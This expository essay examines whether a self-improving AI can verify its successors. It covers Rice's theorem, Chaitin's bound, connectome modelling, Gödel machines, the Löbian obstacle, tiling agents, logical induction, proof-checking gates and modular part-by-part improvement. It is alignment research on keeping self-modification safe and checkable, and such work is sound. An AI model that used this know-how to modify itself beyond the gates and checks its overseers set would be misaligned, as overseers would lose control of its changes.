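A system may need to know only whether a successor has some useful property, such as always printing a legal chess move, and not what its exact answers will be. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the limit to such properties. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

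The proof again builds a program that does the opposite of what is predicted. Suppose a decider exists, and let g be a program that has the property and b one that lacks it. We can then write a program D that obtains its own text and runs the decider on it. If the decider reports that D has the property, D then behaves like b. Otherwise D behaves like g, so the decider is wrong about D in either case.

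Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to improvement. They score programs by how well their outputs meet some objective and set a pass mark. If some programs pass and others fail, no procedure can correctly determine whether every program passes. They call this result the incompleteness of foresight.

### Why many programs are still predictable

Both arguments rule out a single procedure that works for every program, but they don't show that any particular program is unpredictable to everyone. A program that prints 0 a million times is easy to predict, and a program whose loops all repeat a fixed number of times is certain to stop. The diagonal argument also fails against a predictor that sometimes outputs "don't know". If P outputs that for D, P has made no prediction for D to contradict. Many tools that check software for errors work this way, never approving a faulty program but failing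 to approve some sound ones.

A system that writes its own successor can also keep to the kinds of program it knows how to analyse, and discard any draft it can't. Rice's theorem applies only to methods that must work on every program. The theorem also doesn't cover speed or length, which aren't properties of a program's outputs. The system can find out whether a successor finishes a given test sooner by timing it.

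Some forecasts also need much less work than a full simulation. A physicist can calculate the pressure in a heated gas cylinder without tracking individual molecules. A mind might have similar regularities, and neither the diagonal argument nor Rice's theorem rules them out. Egan describes minds that nobody can predict without growing them, which is a plausible guess about some complicated systems.

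### Proving that a successor is more complex

A system faces a different limit if it tries to prove that its successor has a higher Kolmogorov complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any formal system whose theorems are all true, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than L, even though all but finitely many strings do.

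The reason is the same as in Legg's argument about proofs. A program could search for the first proof that K(x) > L for some x, and print that x. Suppose the axioms and the search take 10,000 bits and L is 11,000, which takes 14 bits to write down. The program is then only slightly longer than 10,000 bits. If it found a proof, it would print a string that no program of 11,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. So the formal system contains no such proof, even for a file of a million coin flips.

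The same reasoning applies to a program p and its successor. Suppose that p's text includes the axioms it reasons from, that everything it can prove is true, and that it can prove K(q) > K(p) + c for some successor q. Then another program can find such a q by running the shortest program that prints p, reading the axioms in p's text, searching for the first proof of this form, and printing the q in that proof. This program is K(p) bits long plus a fixed number of bits for the instructions. If c is larger than that fixed number, K(q) is less than K(p) + c, which contradicts what p proved. So p cannot prove that a particular successor is more complex than itself by more than a constant.

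A program can still have excellent evidence that K has risen by more than that, for instance if it has copied a million coin flips into its successor. It can also often prove that a successor is simple, by finding a short program that prints it. Since a better successor need not be more complex, a self-improving system loses little by being unable to prove that a successor is complex.

### A wiring diagram and a worm

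Even a very detailed description may explain little. The best-known example is the wiring diagram of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, published in 1986. The worm is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons. The diagram took fifteen years to make because researchers traced the neurons by hand, with coloured pens on printed microscope images (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). The version used in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) has 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, which link neurons electrically.

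Forty years later, nobody can derive the worm's behaviour from this diagram. In September 2026, Sar and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between wiring, neural activity and behaviour was still unresolved. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, noted that the functions of many neurons are unknown. The wiring does reveal something about movement. Emmons divided the network into ten groups of closely linked neurons that correspond to broad kinds of behaviour. In Sar and colleagues' simulations, the neurons for crawling forwards and backwards fell largely into separate groups, while the circuits that process smell and touch were spread across several groups.

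In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested the wiring diagram more directly. They used light to switch on single neurons in 113 living worms and recorded how the other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. They then compared these responses with those of a computer model based on the wiring.

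Pairs for which the model predicted large responses tended to have larger ones, but its overall fit was poor. Its R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when predictions are perfect, was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The fit improved when Randi and colleagues adjusted the strength and sign of the known connections to match the data, but it was still poor.

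One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better. The signalling can also reverse the apparent effect of a connection. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but this signalling causes it to excite AIY instead.

Models work better when researchers combine the wiring with other measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two attempts to simulate the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated body that can crawl but does not yet reproduce how the worm follows chemicals or temperatures, or how it learns. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. Its makers tuned the properties of the synapses until the simulated activity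 matched recordings from real worms.

*A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) takes its anatomy from the C. elegans wiring diagram and most other settings from brain imaging and electrical recordings. It reproduces the seemingly random switches between forward and backward crawling in the activity of the neurons that control movement. In the published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the same network settles into a state that favours forward movement when it receives no input. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* also constrains its model with the wiring and fits it to recordings of how neurons respond to stimulation.

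Researchers can also forecast the worm's neural activity without using its wiring. Simeon and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues summarise, trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could forecast activity for up to about 20 seconds. Forecasting around two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Such a network can predict some of the worm's activity, but people learn almost nothing from it about how the neurons produce that activity.

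The worm is weaker evidence for the dilemma than it first appears, because a wiring diagram is an incomplete description. Kyllmann and Keesey call such diagrams necessary but not sufficient in *Connectomes* (2026). The number of synapses between two neurons doesn't determine how strongly one affects the other, and the diagram leaves out how excitable each neuron is, what chemicals surround it and how its connections change with experience.

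A wiring diagram can also lead to an explanation. In the fruit fly, researchers used wiring alone to predict that three subtypes of a neuron called Dm3 help detect shapes, and later recordings confirmed this.

A program's text has none of these gaps, so trained neural networks are a clearer example of description without explanation. An engineer can read every number in such a network and run it on any input, and still be unable to explain how it reaches most of its answers.

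### Is there an introspection threshold?

Zhang and colleagues, whose conjecture about self-referential design appears in the previous section, argue that lasting self-improvement requires a system to have a model of how it works as well as a copy of its text. They define introspection as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation. In their introspective program, a simulator runs the program's own text for at most T steps, an evaluator scores the record of that run, and a modifier uses the score to write the successor. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

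This program can't use the simulation to predict its own final decision. Simulating a step takes at least one step, so after T simulated steps the simulated copy is still partway through its own simulation. The program can, however, run one of its parts from start to finish, such as its chess-playing routine on a test position.

The introspection threshold is a supposed critical level of self-modelling. At or above it, each round of improvement brings real gains, while below it errors accumulate and improvement stalls or reverses. Zhang and colleagues define the threshold by whether the system can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of the thing it is improving. They give no number for it because nobody has a suitable measure of a language model's complexity.

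Their first theorem is that an introspective program can reach any program text through a finite chain of successors. The proof chooses the modifier to suit the target. One modifier counts through every possible content of a storage area, with an evaluator that accepts everything, and another then prints the target. Counting up to a particular 1,000-bit text takes about 10³⁰¹ successors. A deterministic program with a fixed modifier has only one chain of successors, which may never reach the target. So the theorem shows that no part of the program is permanently beyond change, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will find improvements.

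The second theorem is that a program must contain a full description of itself if it can make any edit to any part of itself and receives no copy of its text from outside. Such a program can make the empty edit, which amounts to writing out its entire text unchanged, so it must have that text in some form.

Both conditions are strict. A program that can edit only some of its parts may not need a full description of itself, and a program that reads its own file from a disk doesn't need a built-in description. Zhang and colleagues accept the second exception, but they regard such a program as dependent on outside help. They also show that, with a suitable evaluator and modifier, their construction is equivalent to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the change is useful.

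Zhang and colleagues did not test the threshold on a real system. For language models, they review other people's experiments, which conflict. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first had some inside knowledge. Song and colleagues found no such advantage across 21 models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. They add that a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, take up far more room than the text it can read at once, and that no established evidence shows that deployed models can read or control these weights.

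None of this proves that lasting self-improvement requires introspection, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. AlphaZero mastered Go without any explanation of how its network chose moves, so not every kind of improvement requires introspection. But its designers had fixed its learning procedure. A system that rewrites its own learning procedure might need to know more about itself.

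## Can a system know that a successor is better without predicting what it will do?

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, points out that anyone who could predict its moves exactly could have played as well as it did. The programmers still had good reason to run it. Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection* that they knew how the program searched through possible continuations of the game, so they could conclude that it was choosing moves to win and doing so effectively. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, improving such a program makes us surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

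The programmers could be confident in their program without predicting what it would do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess program that is in the same position towards itself when it decides whether to search for another minute. It can't predict what it will conclude, or it would not need to search further, but it has reason to continue only if the further search will also aim at winning.

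Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a self-improving agent must reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. They call this Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not extrapolate past the point where minds greater than his own appear. The abstract of their technical report appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

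The principle applies when the successor makes better choices and the parent doesn't have time to work them all out in advance. It does not cover a successor that only gives the same answers faster, or a parent that has time to run its successor's code in full.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent doesn't reflect this. In that model, an agent scores each option by its expected results and picks the highest. An ideal agent would score the option of building a successor by working out what the successor would do in every situation, so it could predict any successor. They therefore reviewed work on agents that reason by formal proof. A proof can cover infinitely many cases without listing them. For example, a single proof shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even. They thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered proof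 the best available model of abstract reasoning.

### The Gödel machine

The most complete design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gave the initial program two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself.

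The proof searcher starts from axioms about six things:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the cost of each instruction, and which inputs count as reward
- the environment, as far as the designers know it
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of text
- the machine's initial state, including the program's own text
- the utility function, which is the quantity to maximise, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

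An axiom about the hardware might be that a counter increases by one at every step unless a particular bit is set. The program can contain axioms about its own text without an infinite regress, for the same reason that a quine can print its own source code.

The searcher runs programs called proof techniques instead of trying out proofs directly. These programs write proofs using a fixed set of instructions that can't add an invalid step. One instruction records part of the machine's current memory as a theorem, so the machine can establish what a program outputs by running it.

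The search gives each proof technique a share of the running time that halves with every extra bit of the technique's length. If a ten-bit technique needs a million steps to produce a proof, the search will find that proof within about two billion steps, roughly two thousand times as long as running the technique alone. For a 100-bit technique, the factor is about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity because the factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but a factor of 10³⁰ makes it useless in practice. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher must first find the proof that justifies the replacement.

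The search succeeds when it proves a target theorem of the form

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present program)

where u is the expected utility. The machine then runs the new program, which may overwrite everything except a few variables that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that switching to it beats continuing to run the present program, which includes searching further and adopting whatever the search finds later. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite that would raise its reward by 10 percent, but waiting one more minute would give it a rewrite worth 50 percent. If it loses little reward during that minute, waiting is better, so the target theorem for the smaller improvement is false and the machine should not be able to prove it. The theorem therefore rules out greedy choices,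 but it shows only that switching beats waiting for anything this searcher would find from these axioms, not that the new program is the best possible one.

A Gödel machine must have a complete description of its hardware and initial program, and an exact definition of the utility it should maximise. It doesn't need a complete model of the environment, because its axioms can specify a set of possible environments with probabilities. It also doesn't need to predict the successor's outputs, or even calculate the utilities of switching and not switching, as long as it can prove which is larger. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial problem solver has a very long set-up phase, and the environment gives a reward whenever the machine presses a lever. A short proof can show that it is better to abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

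A Gödel machine ignores any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, arguing that humans can't do much in such cases either. But engineers often adopt changes because of test results, without proof. A Gödel machine can use test results too, by proving that a rewrite has a higher expected reward given the results so far and the probabilities in its axioms. Such a proof is only as reliable as those probabilities. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because both start from arbitrary prior assumptions.

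Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. If the axioms state that a sensor never fails and it does, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

It is harder than it sounds to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, although Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy. A faster search mainly makes the next rewrite happen sooner, which is good only if the rewrites that the machine proves useful really are useful. To count on that, the machine has to prove that its own proofs lead to true conclusions.

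In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this is possible. Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

So T can prove that its proofs of φ are reliable only if it can already prove φ. The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

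1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" but does not prove φ.
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system is consistent, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof of φ in T.
3. The enlarged system proves that φ is false. It also proves the implication in step 1, so it proves that T does not prove φ.
4. "T does not prove φ" is equivalent to "the enlarged system is consistent". The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

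Suppose that a program A₁ takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor, A₂, that follows the same rule and uses the same T. By reading A₂'s code, A₁ can prove that if A₂ takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe. To approve A₂, A₁ needs to prove that if A₂ takes b, then b is safe. The missing step is "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, A₁ can prove this only for actions that T already proves safe.

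For any other action, A₁ would have to show that A₂ will never take it, which requires some prediction of A₂'s choices. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, describes this problem, the Löbian obstacle, as the apparent impossibility of trusting future selves to prove their actions safe without predicting those actions. "Trust" here means only being able to prove that the successor's actions will be safe.

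The result is strange because A₂ is exactly as careful as A₁. The same obstacle prevents A₁ from approving its own operation tomorrow. *A simple model of the loebstacle* reduces the problem to a sequence of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. Quitting is better than letting a later agent explode, but they should all continue if none would explode. An agent can have trouble trusting later agents even when they closely resemble it and it knows exactly which agents they are.

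A program can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁. Consider three generations:

- A grandparent reasons in T₂. It can approve a parent that reasons in T₁, because its axioms include the truth of everything T₁ proves.
- The parent can approve a child that reasons in T₀, for the same reason.
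- The child can't approve another program that reasons in T₀. It can approve only programs that reason in something still weaker, or whose actions it can check in advance.

Each generation may be faster than the one before, but it can prove less. This descending chain is a serious problem for endless self-improvement by proof, but a minor one for a thousand rounds of it. Starting from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ allows a million generations, and a program whose system combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest can choose any finite number when it builds its first successor. The lost theorems also have little to do with engineering. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent and T₀ does not, but a proof that a program sorts a list correctly is unlikely to need that fact.

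### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 draft paper on tiling agents. A design tiles if an agent with that design will approve successors that share it. The paper included two ways around the obstacle, Marcello's waterfall and model polymorphism.

Marcello's waterfall is an endless sequence of formal systems in which each can rely on theorems of the next, so the agents never run out of systems. But Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that this reliance can lead an agent to put off an important task forever, which they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must make sure that a button eventually gets pressed. On Monday it reasons that its Tuesday successor will act only on a proof that the button will eventually get pressed. It concludes that the button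 will get pressed, and leaves it alone. The successor reasons the same way about Wednesday, as does each one after it, so the button never gets pressed.

Model polymorphism lets every generation use the same formal system. In a simple version, the system contains a symbol κ that stands for a whole number, and no axiom specifies which one. If a successor proves a statement about κ, its parent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1, provided κ is greater than zero. Suppose the successor proves that it and its descendants will cause no accident for κ generations. The parent can conclude that they will cause none for κ − 1 generations, then add its own generation, which it has checked directly. This proves the original statement for the parent and its descendants.

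This also avoids the procrastination paradox. Since κ might be zero, the parent can't prove that it is safe to leave the button to its successor, so it presses the button itself. But because κ is finite, the agents in this version can't prove safety for all time. They also can't prove that it is safe to delegate a task that somebody must eventually complete.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, made part of this work in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They implemented the principle that any provable statement is true. To avoid contradicting Löb's theorem, they assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that standard set theory can't prove it exists. This assumption let them build a model of HOL4's logic inside that logic. Extending the method to model polymorphism requires an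 infinite hierarchy of such sets. The agent can then approve its successor, but only if it accepts stronger axioms that it can't prove.

Other proposals weaken what the agent claims to know. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of assertibility, roughly what an agent has good grounds to assert, which is weaker than truth. This helps an agent accept another's judgement about a particular action, but endorsing every judgement a successor might make is harder. Weaver therefore considers letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

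*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents a logic of belief in which Löb's theorem can't be derived. Its agents never believe contradictions, but they don't always know whether they know something. This may describe people realistically, but the logic is less useful for a program whose beliefs are exactly the theorems of a system that includes arithmetic, because Löb's theorem applies to that system whichever logic we use to describe the program's beliefs.

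### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem concerns proof, which is all or nothing. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust*, 2025). An agent could then be 99 percent confident in its successor's conclusions without proving them all correct.

Self-reference still causes problems. Let L be the sentence "this agent gives L a probability below one half". If the agent knows that it gives L a probability of 40 percent, it can see that L is true and should be certain of it. If it knows that it gives L 60 percent, it can see that L is false and should give L a probability of zero.

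In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues found a way around this problem, known as probabilistic reflection. If an agent's probability for a statement lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it lies between them. The agent can therefore know its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not always exactly. It gives L a probability of exactly one half, but can't tell whether that probability is a tiny amount lower. The agent gives up very little knowledge, but no feasible computation can produce such probabilities.

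Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It is computable but far too slow for practical use. Each probability works like the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The procedure sets these prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski and colleagues describe the aim as beliefs that are not easily exploited. Perfect beliefs would require knowing every logical consequence of what one knows.

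A logical inductor has a form of self-trust. If it supposes only that next year it will give some statement a probability above 90 percent, its present probability for the statement under that supposition will, in the long run, be at least about 90 percent. It can therefore rely on its later, better-informed beliefs without knowing what they will be or how it will reach them.

This self-trust is Vingean reflection about beliefs, but the guarantee holds only in the limit and sets no time by which the probabilities become reliable. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only later beliefs of the same procedure, and a successor may use a different one.

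A related proposal replaces proofs with arguments that can turn out to be wrong. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies heuristic estimators, which revise an estimate as they receive new arguments. If an estimator learns that there is an argument that a quantity is large, it could raise its estimate before receiving the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this kind of self-trust, because the estimator can revise its estimate later, but so far this is only a plausible hope.

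### What the newer tiling theorems show

Demski and colleagues also prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents can take ordinary actions or modify themselves to force a particular choice in some other situation. In one result, the agent works out a complete plan in a single calculation. Any plan that includes a self-modification has an equivalent plan without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if rewards depend only on outward behaviour. But this agent has already chosen its response to every situation, so it isn't relying on a future self it can't predict.

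A harder theorem covers an agent that makes each decision separately. The agent knows that its decision rule will select its later action, but not which action that will be. This agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself, under assumptions that include that each modification changes only one decision and that the agent doesn't expect its separate decisions to work against each other.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. They expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in better theorems, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good when some of its consequences are always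 still to come.

These theorems concern stability, but a self-improving program also needs to recognise when a change is worth making. The theorems assume that computation uses no resources, so a faster successor would have no advantage. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems are far from giving practical advice. They propose combining tiling with logical induction next, so that the agent has limited time to think, but they have only conjectures about how to do it.

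### Proofs about learned systems

Even if someone removed the Löbian obstacle, we might still be unable to prove anything useful about today's AI. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "drives carefully" or "gives good medical advice", so there is no exact statement to prove. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and its environment includes people and weather. Legg showed that some true statements about the ability of extremely general predictors cannot be proved. Kumar (2017) called proofs premature because specifications for AI were still unclear, although he wanted a formal argument for any system that has to be highly reliable. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs.

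This objection is strong against proving that a learned successor is better overall, but much weaker against proving that it has one particular property under stated assumptions. Suppose a neural network controls an engine's throttle, and a ten-line program acts as the speed limiter. Engineers can prove that the engine stays below its maximum speed whatever the network does, assuming that the sensor and the fuel valve work and that the engine can't speed up faster than a certain rate. They can then retrain the network every night without repeating the proof, because it doesn't depend on the values of the network's billions of parameters.

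*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar idea to programs that modify themselves. A proposer, which may be a person or a language model, suggests a change and supplies a proof that the change has a required property. A small, trusted program called a gate checks the proof and rejects the change if the proof is invalid, however persuasive it looks, so nobody has to trust the proposer. Amin argues that earlier self-modifying systems, including Lenat's Eurisko, became ungovernable because such checking was impractical. Proof checkers are now practical at a larger scale, and language models can write proofs for them.

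Amin has built a working example from a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the program on the level below. A program can change the rule that its interpreter uses to apply one thing to another. Every change must be a conservative extension, meaning it may give meaning to new expressions but must preserve the results of old ones. One accepted change lets the program apply a number to other numbers by multiplying them all together, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and no valid proof that the change is conservative could exist.

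The gate avoids the Löbian obstacle because the program doesn't have to prove that the proof checker is reliable. The designers rely on the checker for other reasons, such as its small size and long record of use, much as mathematicians rely on arithmetic without a proof of its consistency. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own reasoning, but that reasoning can be reliable without such a proof. In Amin's tower, a program can change even a gate's rules, but only if the gate one level up approves. In a finite tower, nothing inside the tower can approve changes to the top gate, so the designers must either leave that gate fixed or judge changes to it themselves.

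A proof of conservative extension also doesn't show that a change is an improvement. It shows that (+ 1 2) still gives 3, but not that writing (2 3 4) for a multiplication is useful. Schmidhuber allows a similar compromise in a variant of the Gödel machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove will not lower expected utility. Amin's condition is easier to prove because it concerns only the results of expressions, whereas Schmidhuber's still covers everything that affects the machine's future reward.

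## When can a system improve itself one part at a time?

A mechanic can fit a better fuel pump without understanding the gearbox. She needs to know that the engine relies on the pump to deliver fuel at a certain pressure through a pipe of a certain width. She also needs a way to tell whether the new pump is better, such as measuring how steadily it holds that pressure. A part's interface is what the rest of the system relies on it to do, however it works inside.

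If a program has parts with clear interfaces, it may be able to improve itself one part at a time. The dilemma's third premise, that nobody can deliberately design what they do not understand, is then much less of an obstacle, because the program has to understand only the part it is changing. Reductionism would hold for such a program. Reductionism here means the view that one can understand and improve a system through its parts taken separately, and holism is the view that one can't.

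### Replacing every part of an agent

Suppose an AI agent handles repair requests for a lift maintenance company. Its planner decides what to do about each request. Its memory index finds records of similar repairs. Its learner uses finished jobs to update the planner's estimates of which repairs work.

The agent starts with the memory index. The interface is simple: the planner sends the index a description of a fault and relies on getting ten relevant records back within a tenth of a second. To measure how well the index works, the agent takes a thousand old requests and counts how many of the records that proved useful appear among the ten. The present index compares each description with all one million records. The agent writes a new index that sorts the records into groups beforehand and searches only the closest groups. It runs both versions on the old requests, finds that the new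 one is faster and misses no more useful records than the old one, and switches to it. The agent does not need to consider how the planner uses the records or how the learner works.

The learner, which comes next, receives finished jobs and returns estimates, so the agent can measure how well those estimates forecast jobs the learner hasn't seen. The planner receives a request and ten records and returns a list of steps, and the agent can measure how many test faults those steps fix. The old planner can help write the new one because it keeps running until the switch.

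After three replacements, the original planner, index and learner are all gone. The successor may be much longer and more complex than the original agent, but no replacement required a model of the whole agent.

However, the interfaces and measures stay the same, which limits what the agent can improve. If the planner would do better with fifty records than with ten, the agent won't discover this by testing indexes that return ten. To change the interface, it has to change the index and the planner together.

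How much assurance the agent gets also depends on the kind of replacement. If the new index always returns the same ten records as the old one, but faster, the planner will make the same decisions, provided that timing doesn't affect them. A proof about the index then applies to the whole agent, much like Amin's proofs that a change preserves old results. If the new index returns different records, the agent has to rely on its measure to reflect what the planner needs.

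### Counting the trials

Suppose a system has ten parts and ten candidate versions of each. If the best version of each part does not depend on the other parts, the system can test each part separately, which takes 10 × 10 = 100 trials. If a version might work well only with particular versions of all the other parts, the system may have to try all 10¹⁰ combinations. At an hour per trial, the first search takes about four days and the second more than a million years.

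Many cases fall in between. If the parts form five pairs, and the best choice within a pair doesn't depend on the other pairs, the system needs 5 × 10² = 500 trials, or about three weeks.

Simon (1962) gives a similar example in *The Architecture of Complexity*. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one in about 500 attempts. Having separate dials helps the burglar only if they click, and the click serves the same purpose as the agent's measure for a single part.

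### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and AI, also gave a reason to expect complex systems to have separable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers phoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

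Let p be the probability that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. To complete n parts in a row without a call, he must on average add this many parts, including those he loses:

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

With p = 0.01, Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption. He manages this in only about 43 of every million attempts, and adds about 2.3 million parts per finished watch. Hora has to complete 111 units of ten, and he adds about 10.6 parts on average to complete each one, or about 1,170 per watch. If adding a part takes ten seconds, Hora finishes a watch in just over three hours and Tempus in about 800 eight-hour days.

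Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon put the figure at about 4,000 because he estimated that each of Hora's attempts used five parts, although most attempts succeed and use ten. The ratio depends heavily on p. If the phone rings only once per thousand parts, Tempus takes about one and a half times as long.

When a program rewrites itself, one faulty change can spoil all the changes made since the last test. Suppose that one change in a hundred is faulty and the program can't tell which. If it makes 1,000 changes before testing the result, the result will almost never work. If it can test after every ten, about nine batches in ten will pass, and it loses only ten changes each time it discards a batch that fails.

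Simon applied the argument to evolution. Complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build on, so complex things in nature should mostly consist of parts within parts. He warned that his assumptions were unrealistic and that nobody should take the numbers seriously.

### Near-decomposable systems

Stable parts are easier to work on separately if they don't affect one another much. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly, but the parts interact weakly with one another. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days,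 the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

Over short periods, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, it depends on them only through some overall quantity, such as a room's average temperature. Once the cubicles in each room have reached about the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

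The repair agent is nearly decomposable if the planner's success depends on the memory index only through how often and how quickly useful records arrive. The agent can then use those two numbers to predict how a new index will affect the planner, without tracing individual records through the system. But weak interactions can still add up over time. Because the learner learns from jobs that the planner chose with the help of the index, a small bias in the records might take months to show, and a one-day test would miss it.

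Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, although he thought they were common in nature. He also left open to what extent we understand the world because it has this structure, and to what extent it only seems to have this structure because we fail to notice or understand anything else.

His evolutionary argument has little bearing on the inside of a neural network, because training adjusts huge numbers of connections together, in small steps, and doesn't have to assemble finished units into a whole. A network may still develop separable parts, but the watchmaker parable isn't a strong reason to expect them. The argument applies better to the ordinary software around a network, which people write in pieces and test as they go.

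### How much one part can contribute

Even when a system can safely improve a part, the whole may gain little. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, says how little. If a part takes up a fraction f of the total running time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose the repair agent spends 70 percent of its time on planning, 20 percent on searching its memory and 10 percent on learning. A memory index that is ten times faster would make the agent only 1.22 times faster. Even an index that took no time would make it only 1.25 times faster, because planning and learning would still take as long as before. Doubling the planner's speed would make the agent 1.54 times faster.

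The agent can find out which part to work on by timing each one, without knowing how any of them works. It has to keep timing them, since each part's share of the total time changes as other parts get faster. Once the index is ten times faster, planning takes 85 percent of the remaining time.

The law is less restrictive for a system that can improve all its parts. If the planner, the index and the learner each become ten times faster, so does the agent. The limit comes from whatever the system can't speed up. Suppose each round of self-improvement takes one day to write a new version and nine days to test it. If the agent learns to write ten times faster, the round only shortens from ten days to 9.1.

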